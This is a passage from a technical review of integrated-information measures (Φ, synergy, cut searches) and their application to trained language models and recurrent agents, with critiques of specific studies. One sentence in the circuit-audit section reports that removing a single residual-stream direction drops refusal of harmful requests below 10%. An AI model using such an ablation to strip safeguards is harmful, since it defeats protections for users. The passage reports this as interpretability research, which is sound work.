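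The current version of IIT instead divides by the number of connections that could cross the cut, as *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) explains. In a latent with 768 coordinates, 767 pairs of coordinates lie across a cut that separates one coordinate from the rest, and 147,456 lie across an even cut. An even cut can therefore have up to 192 times the loss of the one-coordinate cut and still be selected. The same division also helps with the bias of the Gaussian formula, which adds about ab/N nats of spurious integration to a cut with a units on one side and b on the other. Dividing by ab leaves about 1/N for every cut, so the bias no longer favours lopsided cuts, although the reported loss still contains the full ab/N.

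### How many cuts there are

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to cut n units into two groups, because each unit can go in either group, swapping the groups gives the same cut, and neither group can be empty. That is 8,191 cuts for 14 units, 524,287 for 20, and about 8 × 10²³⁰ for 768.

Allowing more than two parts adds many more cuts. Twelve units have 2,047 two-way cuts but about 4.2 million divisions in total. For the measures that Kitazono and colleagues studied, the weakest cut is always two-way if there is no correction for size, because further divisions only add to the loss. IIT 4.0 also distinguishes cuts by the direction of influence they sever. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the computational complexity of its search as on the order of n!.

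### Queyranne's algorithm

Maurice Queyranne's algorithm finds the weakest two-way cut without trying them all, provided that the loss is submodular. Let f(S) be the loss from cutting a group S off from all the other units. Then f is submodular if

f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T)

whenever T contains S and u is outside T. In other words, adding a unit to a small group raises the loss by at least as much as adding it to a larger group. The algorithm, which *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) describes, works as follows:

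1. Find two units t and u such that, of all the cuts that separate them, the one that isolates u loses least. A submodular loss always has such a pair.
2. Record this cut as a candidate. The weakest cut overall is either this one or one that keeps t and u together.
3. Merge t and u into one unit and repeat until only one unit is left. The candidate with the smallest loss is the weakest cut.

The mutual information between the parts, counting each part's present and next states together, is submodular. Stochastic interaction and the geometric measure are not, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the weakest cut for them. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on Gaussian networks of 14 units, where they could check every cut. For stochastic interaction, it found the weakest cut every time. For the geometric measure, it found the weakest cut in all randomly connected networks and in 97% of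 those made of two unconnected halves. In the few networks where it failed, the value was nearly correct, but the cut isolated one unit instead of separating the halves.

For larger networks, they compared the results of Queyranne's algorithm with those of a Monte Carlo search, which samples cuts at random but favors those with a low loss. The two methods always agreed in these tests, which used networks of 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for the geometric measure. They also agreed on recordings from 64 electrode channels on a monkey's brain. With 50 units, the Monte Carlo search typically reached the answer after about 8,000 evaluations of the loss, compared with 41,699 for Queyranne's algorithm, but it needed around 300,000 to confirm convergence.

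For n units, the search takes roughly n³/3 evaluations, or about 151 million for 768 coordinates. Extrapolating the paper's timing curves to that size gives just over a day for stochastic interaction and about a century for the geometric measure. The estimate for stochastic interaction is optimistic because each evaluation also gets slower as the matrices grow. Both estimates assume the Gaussian formula. With a neural estimator, a researcher might have to train a new network for each evaluation.

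Even the submodular measure stops being submodular when it is corrected for size. In Toker and Sommer's test on 100 simulated networks with 14 or 16 nodes, Queyranne's algorithm found the best cut of the geometric measure divided by K in only 3. It isolated a single node in 49 of the networks, although the best cut did so in only one.

### Spectral clustering

Toker and Sommer propose a different shortcut for the normalized measure. They calculate the correlations between units, discard correlations below a threshold, and use spectral clustering to divide the remaining network into two groups of roughly similar size. They repeat this at many thresholds to get a shortlist of cuts, then keep the cut with the lowest normalized loss.

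On the same 100 simulated networks, the method found the best cut 95 times. It was less accurate on sets of 14 electrodes from two monkeys, finding the best cut in 46 of 112 sets for one animal and 67 of 112 for the other. When it missed, the cut it chose was close in value to the best one, with an average error of at most 0.0002 bits on the normalized scale.

To test larger networks, Toker and Sommer split simulated networks into two disconnected halves, so that they knew where the weakest cut was. They compared the estimated cut with the true one using the Rand index, the share of pairs of nodes that both cuts keep together or both cuts separate. The index exceeded 0.8 for 39 of 40 networks with 100 nodes, but for only 10 of 40 with 300 nodes, even with 100,000 time points. The estimated losses remained close to those at the true cut. With that many nodes, several very different cuts can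 have nearly the same loss, so a good estimate of the loss doesn't necessarily identify the boundary between two parts.

The method also assumes that units that influence each other are correlated at the same moment. This assumption fails for the earlier pair x₁′ = −0.8 x₂ + noise and x₂′ = 0.8 x₁ + noise, where each node influences the other's next value but the two are uncorrelated at any one time. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so if a researcher uses them as units, the clustering has no correlations to group them by.

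### Fixed partitions

A researcher can avoid the search by choosing the partition in advance. One option is the atomic partition, which makes every unit its own part. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, propose another, the maximum modularity partition, which groups units so that connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. A standard algorithm finds such groups quickly even in large networks.

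They simulated 15 networks of 12 nodes, cut each into equal halves in all 462 possible ways, and checked whether the measures were reliably lower for the severed versions. They report that both partitions allow quick and reliable calculation. But detecting a drop after severing a network is easier than assigning the network the right value. For example, suppose a system consists of two separate copies of the earlier two-node system, which has 0.124 bits of whole-minus-sum information. The weakest cut runs between the copies and loses nothing, while the atomic partition gives 0.25 bits. Each further copy adds 0.124 bits, so a large collection of unrelated pairs would look highly integrated.

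### The smallest of many estimates

Choosing the smallest of many noisy estimates makes the result too low. If 1,000 cuts each truly lose 1 bit and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the smallest estimate averages about 0.68 bits. In practice, all the estimates come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker. A simple remedy is to select the cut using half the data and estimate its loss using the other half. The selected cut may still be the wrong one, but the errors that led to its selection no longer lower its estimated loss.

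### Networks that behave alike

These methods assume that enough data will give the right answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true. It uses networks of four and five binary units, small enough that φ, the system-level integrated information of IIT 4.0, can be calculated exactly. The calculation finds the past and next states that a network's current state specifies most strongly, then computes the loss L and the number of severed connections e for every directed cut (150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five). It selects the cut with the smallest L/e, and φ is that cut's loss L, up to a cap.

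The first example is a recurrent network of four units. Each unit reads the other three and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, but sometimes makes an error. The input is the present value of unit 1, and the output is its value two steps later. The starting values of the other units each enter the result twice and cancel, so the output depends only on the input and the errors, and it equals the input 57.8% of the time. The second network is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. After two copies, the output again equals the input 57.8% of the time.

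The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits and the chain has a φ of 0. Trials that use only this input and output can't distinguish the two networks, however many are run. Recording one suitable internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four internal units gives the same odds after about four trials.

He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves identically after any chosen number of steps and has a φ of 0. The counterpart's first units receive no input, so cutting the connections into them loses nothing. If φ could be calculated for a transformer, it would be 0 for a single forward pass by the same argument, as long as each layer's units counted as separate units.

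Internal recordings must also be complete. Suppose a researcher sets the starting state of the recurrent network and records three of the four units one step later. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own next value, which isn't recorded. If the three recorded units are each right about 82% of the time, φ could be anything from 0 to 1.13 bits, however much data the researcher collects. It reaches 1.13 bits only if the fourth unit is exactly as reliable as the others, and is otherwise at most 1.04 bits. Recording the same three units after two steps helps, because by then the fourth unit has influenced them.

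A researcher can record every activation in a trained network. But an analysis restricted to ten principal components, one token position or the features of a sparse autoencoder omits some of that information, which could matter just as the hidden unit does here.

### Jumps where the selected cut changes

φ can be unstable even when we measure every unit, because it selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, L/e, but reports the total loss, L. In another network of four units, one cut severs three connections and loses 0.267 bits, while a second severs ten and loses 0.889 bits. Both lose 0.0889 bits per connection. A tiny change in one unit's reliability breaks the tie, and φ is then about 0.27 or 0.89 bits, depending on the direction of the change.

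To find out how common such jumps are, He and colleagues generated 400 random networks of four units and varied their parameters along random directions. They found 849 jumps, of which 99% changed φ by at least 25%. A change of cut caused 720 of the 849 jumps, and a change in the past or next state that the network specified most strongly caused nearly all the others. When they used the same quantity, L, both to select the cut and to report the result, the jumps caused by changes of cut disappeared.

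A model that fits the data well can still give the wrong φ. He and colleagues fitted networks to 262,144 observed transitions, and the networks' predictions were almost perfect. About 1% of the fitted networks still had a φ that was off by more than 20%.

### The cost of establishing a claim

Instead of estimating φ, a researcher might only want to establish that it exceeds some value c. He and colleagues look for rules that make such a claim falsely with a probability of at most α, whatever the true network is. The difficulty depends on the false alternative that is hardest to rule out. Let θ be the true network, θ′ a network for which the claim is false, and P_a the distribution of outcomes in experiment a. The information distance is

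D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ w_a D(P_a under θ ‖ P_a under θ′),

where w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D* is the evidence per trial, in nats, against the closest false alternative when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible. If it is zero, as in the examples with identical data, the claim can't be established. Otherwise, any rule that is certain to establish it eventually needs an average of at least

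ln(1/α) / D*

trials. He and colleagues also prove that an adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as α shrinks, without knowing the network in advance.

For example, suppose we claim that a coin lands heads more than half the time, and α is 0.05. If the true rate is 60%, D* is 0.020 nats and the minimum is about 150 tosses. If it is 51%, the minimum is about 15,000. In this example, the claim takes fewer tosses to establish when it is true by a wider margin.

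This no longer holds near a jump. In the network where φ is either about 0.27 or 0.89 bits, φ exceeds 0.5 by about 0.4 bits on the high side. But a network just across the jump produces almost the same data and has a φ of 0.27, so D* shrinks with the square of the distance to the jump. The table gives the amount of data needed for α = 0.05. Distance is the change in log₂(2p), where p is one unit's reliability.

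| Distance from the edge | φ minus 0.5, in bits | Minimum average number of transitions | Median number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.43 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0025 | 0.39 | 800,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.000625 | 0.39 | 13 million | 176 million |

In the last row, a change of only about 0.0003 in the unit's reliability would reach the edge. Such cases also dominate the average amount of data needed. The claim was true for 87% of 6,000 randomly drawn networks, always by at least 0.13 bits, yet the 99th percentile of the amount of data needed was 880 times the median.

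### Why a test can succeed where an estimate fails

No estimator of φ can be accurate on both sides of a jump, because the data are almost the same but the correct values are far apart. A lower bound can be valid on both sides if it stays below the smaller value. When all four units of the first recurrent network are right about 82% of the time, φ is 1.129 bits. If one unit's reliability drops by 0.0001, φ falls to 0.328 bits. With 65,536 transitions from the network with equally reliable units, ordinary estimates were off by an average of 0.80 bits, but all 256 datasets gave lower bounds of at least 0.31 bits. So did every dataset from the slightly altered network.

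The resulting conclusion is weak. At the tie, the true value is 1.129 bits, but no valid method can reliably establish more than 0.328 bits unless the researcher knows that the units are equally reliable.

For claims above that limit, one approach is to estimate every transition probability and check that φ exceeds c for all values the data allow. A more efficient test compares the probability of the data under a fixed mixture of models with their highest probability under any network with φ ≤ c. The researcher accepts the claim once the first probability is at least 1/α times the second. In a third network, this test needed a median of about 39,000 transitions to accept the claim that φ > 1.004 bits, 4 to 13 times fewer than the first approach under the same assumptions. But the test requires a search over every network for which the claim is false. He and colleagues could do this because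 the networks were so simple that only six of the 150 cuts mattered.

### Audits of language models

He and colleagues then applied the theory to language models, but made claims about circuits instead of φ. They ran a model on two prompts with different correct answers, copied the outputs of a set of attention heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

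Models with similar behaviour can have different circuits. In one task, a sentence included two people's names, and the model had to complete it with the name that had appeared only once. GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture were all at least 98.9% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while the other five models needed two each.

The main test covered seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, He and colleagues recorded claims of the form "some set of at most k heads is enough" and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to establish them. They established 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The three claims they could not establish were all within about 0.1 percentage points of the threshold. In five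 models that refuse most harmful requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to establish that removing a single direction from the residual stream lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests to below 10%.

These audits establish claims about circuits but not about φ, which He and colleagues did not calculate for any language model. A set of heads can be sufficient to switch the answer without being integrated. For example, three heads could each push the answer a third of the way without influencing one another, so that no single head switches it but all three together do.

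The audits show the danger of selecting a set and reporting its score from the same data. When He and colleagues tested every candidate set in the GPT-2 models on the same 100 prompts and trusted the best score, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%.

### From four units to a latent

The jumps don't depend on binary units. Any measure that selects a cut by its normalized loss but reports the raw loss can jump when two cuts tie on normalized loss. This includes whole-minus-sum information with its original rule. If a measure on 768 coordinates divides the loss by the number of possible connections across the cut, a tie between a one-coordinate cut and an even cut could change the reported value by a factor of 192. Selecting and reporting the same raw loss avoids this, because the minimum of finitely many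 continuous functions is continuous, but the selected cut is likely to be lopsided.

We don't know how often trained networks come close to a jump. In random networks with four units, 26% of scans in one family and 44% in another met at least one jump. With five units, the shares were 33% and 48%. Such a small increase from one extra unit is weak evidence about networks with hundreds of units. The cost theorems also assume finitely many possible outcomes, so applying them to activations would require binning the values or limiting their precision, and either one means choosing a resolution again.

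Without normalization, it is much easier to show that integration is low than that it is high. A single cut with a small loss on fresh data puts an upper limit on the integration of the whole latent, however the cut was found. A lower limit requires showing that none of the 8 × 10²³⁰ possible cuts has a loss below that limit. This need not take an impossible amount of data, because one sample of activations provides evidence about every cut, but it does require a proof or an exact search that covers them all. Queyranne's algorithm can do this search if the loss is submodular and the covariances are known. If the covariances are estimated, the researcher must also bound the error for every cut simultaneously.

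## Measurements on trained language models

Many of these difficulties become smaller if a researcher reduces each unit of a network to a single number and compares only two units at a time. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a language model so far, takes this approach. It finds a consistent pattern across several models, but the synergy score it uses can be high for units that don't interact.

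### Synergy and redundancy between heads

The study covers models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with attention heads as units. It also covers DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units are experts (alternative feedforward blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token). The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model 60 short prompts, such as grammar corrections, sums and requests for stories, and let it write 100 tokens in reply to each.
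2. At every token, record the length of each head's output vector, so that each head becomes a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, apply integrated information decomposition (ΦID), with tokens as time steps. Keep two of the sixteen atoms, synergistic → synergistic as the pair's synergy and redundant → redundant as its redundancy.
4. Average both scores over all prompts and over all pairs that include a given head.
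5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

In every model, the resulting rank was highest on average in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core", after a similar finding in the human brain. They also tracked Pythia-1B through its training, using its public checkpoints. The pattern was absent at the earliest checkpoints and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

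Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same two atoms to Qwen3-8B-Base as it solved school mathematics problems, and again found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. But when they used feedforward blocks instead of heads, synergy rose gradually with depth and was strongest towards the later intermediate layers.

### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

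To test how much the synergistic heads affect the model's predictions, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. They gave the damaged model text that the intact model had written and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. In all four models tested, removing the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more than removing units at random.

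They then added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT.

The last experiment tested whether training synergistic heads also works better than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but updated only half of its heads, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, and ran each condition five times. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The advantage, measured as Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages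 divided by the standard deviation between runs, with a correction for small samples. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the three conditions didn't differ significantly.

A g of 1.4 with five runs per condition corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a t-test, so the advantage over random heads is far less certain than the advantage over redundant ones. A large g can also result from very consistent runs rather than a large gain in accuracy. Each run's score was its best benchmark result from six checkpoints, which inflates the scores, but probably about equally in every condition.

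A bigger concern is that the groups of heads differ in depth as well as synergy. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the redundant ones are mostly near the two ends, and the randomly selected ones come from all layers. The results of all these experiments could therefore arise because middle layers matter more for mathematics, whether or not synergy is the reason. Comparing high- and low-ranked heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

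### One number per head

The design avoids several problems described in earlier sections. Each calculation uses only four numbers, the lengths of two heads' outputs at two moments, whereas two successive latents of a small model together have 1,536 dimensions. It doesn't require searching for a cut or choosing axes, since the architecture fixes the heads. The two lengths also leave out most of the network's state, so they don't determine their own next values, and the mutual information stays finite without added noise.

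Measuring only the length of a head's output discards its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have length 5, but they change the residual stream in very different ways. A head that switched between them would look completely inactive by this measure.

Length also depends on some arbitrary details of the weights. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measure the output before the head's output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Rotating the coordinates there doesn't change the length, but stretching one of them does. Suppose a head's output alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its length is always 1, so the length carries no information over time. Doubling the weights that produce the first coordinate and halving the output weights that multiply it doesn't change the vectors the head writes to the stream, but the length now alternates between 2 and 1, so each value perfectly predicts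 the next. Measuring the length after the output matrix would solve this problem.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. They also acknowledge that they left out the ordinary feedforward blocks, tested training only by fine-tuning, and used their own prompts instead of large standard benchmarks.

### Synergy without interaction

The synergy score itself has a less obvious problem. If two independent cells each keep their value, 0 or 1, forever, each carries 1 bit into the next step, and whole-minus-sum information is zero. But if redundancy is defined as the minimum mutual information, the synergistic → synergistic atom is 2 bits. Four other atoms of −1 bit each bring the total back to the correct 2 bits, but a study that reports only the synergistic → synergistic atom leaves them out.

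The same happens with continuous values. If two heads are independent, but each one's length has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, the pair's synergy is about 2.4 bits. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.42 bits. In general, the synergy is twice the information that the less persistent head's previous length gives about its current length.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) states that the study of heads, which Rosas also co-wrote, used minimum mutual information. The study's methods section gives an older redundancy formula, but that formula also yields 2 bits for the two cells.

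A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its activity is persistent and unlike that of other heads. This would also explain some other results. Removing a head does more damage if no other head does the same job. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the scores as connection strengths and found that the synergy network had short paths between all its heads, while the redundancy network was divided into modules. We would expect short paths if every pair of unrelated heads counts as synergistic.

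It is unknown how much of the middle-layer pattern comes from persistence. The earlier control of pairing histories from unrelated texts would show this, unlike shuffling the tokens, because any synergy that remains after this pairing can't come from interaction.

Two attention heads can show real dependence without affecting each other. When the time steps are tokens, both heads can follow the same feature of the text, such as the ends of sentences.

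### From pairs to groups

Even correct scores for every pair would not show whether a larger group is integrated. In the earlier example of three bits with an even number of ones, the group is synergistic even though every pair is independent. Conversely, a model could contain many strongly interacting pairs with no links between one pair and another, so its weakest cut would lose nothing. Riedl and Rosas describe the result for heads as evidence about the density of pairwise synergy and note that such an analysis cannot detect synergy among three or more units.

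*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) looked at groups of three heads in the early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It gives each pair a term equal to its mutual information, and each triple a term equal to its total correlation minus the terms of its pairs. For example, if three bits are identical, each pair shares 1 bit, so the pairs add up to 3 bits, but the total correlation is only 2 bits, so the triple's term is −1. Every triple the study computed had a negative term, which means the heads were redundant. The ΦID studies also found redundancy in early layers. The middle layers, where synergy among larger groups would be most interesting, remain untested.

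### A reward inspired by integrated information

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, used a related quantity to train a model. They take the vectors that represent the generated tokens, reduce them to between three and six principal components, and set each component to 1 if it is above the mean and to 0 otherwise. Each token is then in one of at most 64 states. Counting which state follows which gives a table of transition probabilities. From this table they calculate what IIT calls intrinsic information. For the next state, it is

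p(next | current) · log [ p(next | current) / p(next) ],

where p(next) is an average over all possible current states. They use the next state that gives the highest value, do the same for the previous state, and add the two.

This reward is high when each state nearly determines the states before and after it. It does not measure integration, because the calculation never divides the system into parts. Two independent cells that keep their values score 2 bits in each direction, or 4 bits in total, although their Φ is zero. The table also describes transitions in a compressed version of the text's representation, whereas IIT requires the network's own transition rule.

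Akbari and colleagues also tried the full Φ, but it takes so much computation that they could use only three units. Responses became shorter in most settings, but more so when the model was rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy hardly changed.

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers plus the intrinsic-information reward. The table shows average response length (in tokens) and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark (MATH-500) and a science benchmark (GPQA).

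| Training | MATH-500 length | MATH-500 accuracy | GPQA length | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2,831 | 89% | 5,753 | 17% |
| Correct answers only | 2,930 | 90% | 5,172 | 40% |
| With intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248 | 89% | 3,988 | 23% |
| With intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059 | 89% | 4,846 | 23% |

Responses became up to 31% shorter, and accuracy stayed at or above the original model's. On GPQA, however, the extra reward removed most of the improvement from rewarding correct answers alone.

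The effect also depended on how much text went into the transition table. In preliminary tests on a smaller model, responses became about 60% shorter when each had its own table, and more than 30% shorter when all responses to a prompt shared one. Responses became 5% longer when a whole batch shared a table. A state that occurs only once has one recorded successor, so it looks perfectly predictable. Part of the reward may therefore come from sparse counts.

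### Recurrent agents

Recurrent networks suit these measures better because their state has a fixed size and changes over a single sequence of time steps. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained feedforward and recurrent agents by reinforcement learning in six simulated environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They ran each combination of environment, architecture and algorithm ten times and recorded a 64-dimensional latent vector throughout training.

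Their measure, Φr, is whole-minus-sum information plus the atom that is redundant at both steps. It is zero for two independent parts, so it avoids the false synergy described above. To reduce 64 units to two parts, they calculated the mutual information between every pair of units and used a spectral method to approximate the weakest cut. They then averaged the units in each part and applied ΦID to the two averages. Early in training, Φr predicted an agent's final reward better than a set of standard measures of its representations did.

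The averaging step is a weakness because mutual information ignores the sign of a correlation, while an average depends on it. If one unit is always the exact negative of another, the two share as much information as identical units, so the method tends to put them in the same half, where averaging cancels them out. In a standard recurrent unit, flipping the sign of a coordinate and adjusting the weights can change Φr without changing the network's behaviour.

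*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) applies the same method to agents that learned, without reward, to predict their observations in a small grid world. Each agent has a fast 16-dimensional latent that encodes the current observation and a slow, recurrent 12-dimensional latent that accumulates history. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a measurement on a learned world model.

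Across 30 seeds, Φr averaged 1.42 in the slow latent and 0.011 in the fast one. When Pae shuffled the time steps within each episode, the slow latent's Φr fell by 99.4%, so it depended on their order. But untrained agents with the same architecture averaged 2.98, about twice the value for trained agents. A high Φr therefore doesn't show that training has produced integration, and Pae warns against interpreting it that way.

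Pae argues that learning instead changes the composition of Φr. The synergistic → synergistic atom averaged −0.51 before training and +0.12 after, and it stayed nearly constant in trained agents when the environment's noise pattern changed. However, the size and sign of a single atom can depend on the redundancy function. Pae notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of this architecture from those of learned recurrence in general.

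Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, which they updated in August 2026, avoid estimation problems by using very small systems. Their agents learn to drive around a track without touching the walls, and each agent's internal model has two, three or four binary nodes. The agents follow active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to minimise a quantity called free energy. Here it measures how badly the agent's model predicts the next observation. With 1,000 agents of each size, the researchers could calculate Φ as IIT 3.0 and 4.0 define it, along with a simpler measure that adds up the influences between different nodes:

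Φ_T = Σ I(Xᵢ′ ; all other nodes | Xᵢ, action).

Agents with lower free energy tended to have a higher Φ_T, and the correlation became stronger as the number of nodes grew. It was strong at four nodes. The correlation was weaker for the IIT 3.0 measure and weaker still for the IIT 4.0 measures. Total correlation, which doesn't compare a whole with its parts over time, tracked free energy about as well as Φ_T did. Low free energy barely correlated with success at the task. Its correlation with the share of time spent away from the walls was between −0.11 and 0.02, and some agents with very low free energy were stuck against a wall almost all the time.

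### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published measurements of organismal, colonial or driven individuality, local integration, or lineages on the latents of a trained language model or world model. Nobody seems to have applied a Φ-type measure to a large Dreamer-type world model, to the features of a sparse autoencoder, or to the full residual stream of a language model with a search for the weakest cut. He and colleagues audited circuits in language models and in trained recurrent networks, but calculated integrated information only for small binary networks.

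### Controls

The table lists the controls that a measurement on a trained network needs and the studies in this section that ran them.

| Control | What it checks | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Whether the architecture alone produces the result | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, on early checkpoints; Pae |
| Shuffled time | Whether the result depends on the order of states | Pae |
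| Histories from unrelated runs | Whether persistence alone produces the result | None found |
| Random rotation | Whether the chosen axes matter | None found |
| Other seeds | Whether the result holds for separately trained copies | Pae; Pigozzi and Levin; Langer and colleagues |
| Other units or dictionaries | Whether the result depends on the choice of parts | Zhang and colleagues, with feedforward blocks; no study used sparse autoencoders |
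| Varied noise or resolution | Whether an arbitrary scale sets the value | None found |
| Interventions | Whether the measured units affect behaviour | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families, which is good evidence that it is general, but they didn't compare copies of one model trained from different seeds. Their five runs per condition repeated the fine-tuning, not the measurement. They also added noise to the weights, which tests how much the heads matter but doesn't show how the synergy score varies with the measurement's resolution.

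Random rotation suits studies that treat the coordinates of a latent as parts, but studies of whole heads have no reason to mix the heads. The recurrent agents are an intermediate case because their gates act on each coordinate separately, which gives the axes some meaning. A rotation would show whether those coordinates score differently from arbitrary directions. A study of sparse-autoencoder features would instead need to train several dictionaries with different seeds, because many features change with the seed.

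Pae plans to compare the slow latent with artificial signals that have the same variance and persistence, and to check whether the approximate weakest cut is stable. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating an analysis with a different time lag and with a redundancy function from another family. They also suggest testing the whole procedure on simple systems where the correct atoms are known. Two independent cells that keep their values would be a good first test, because a score meant to detect integration should be zero for them.
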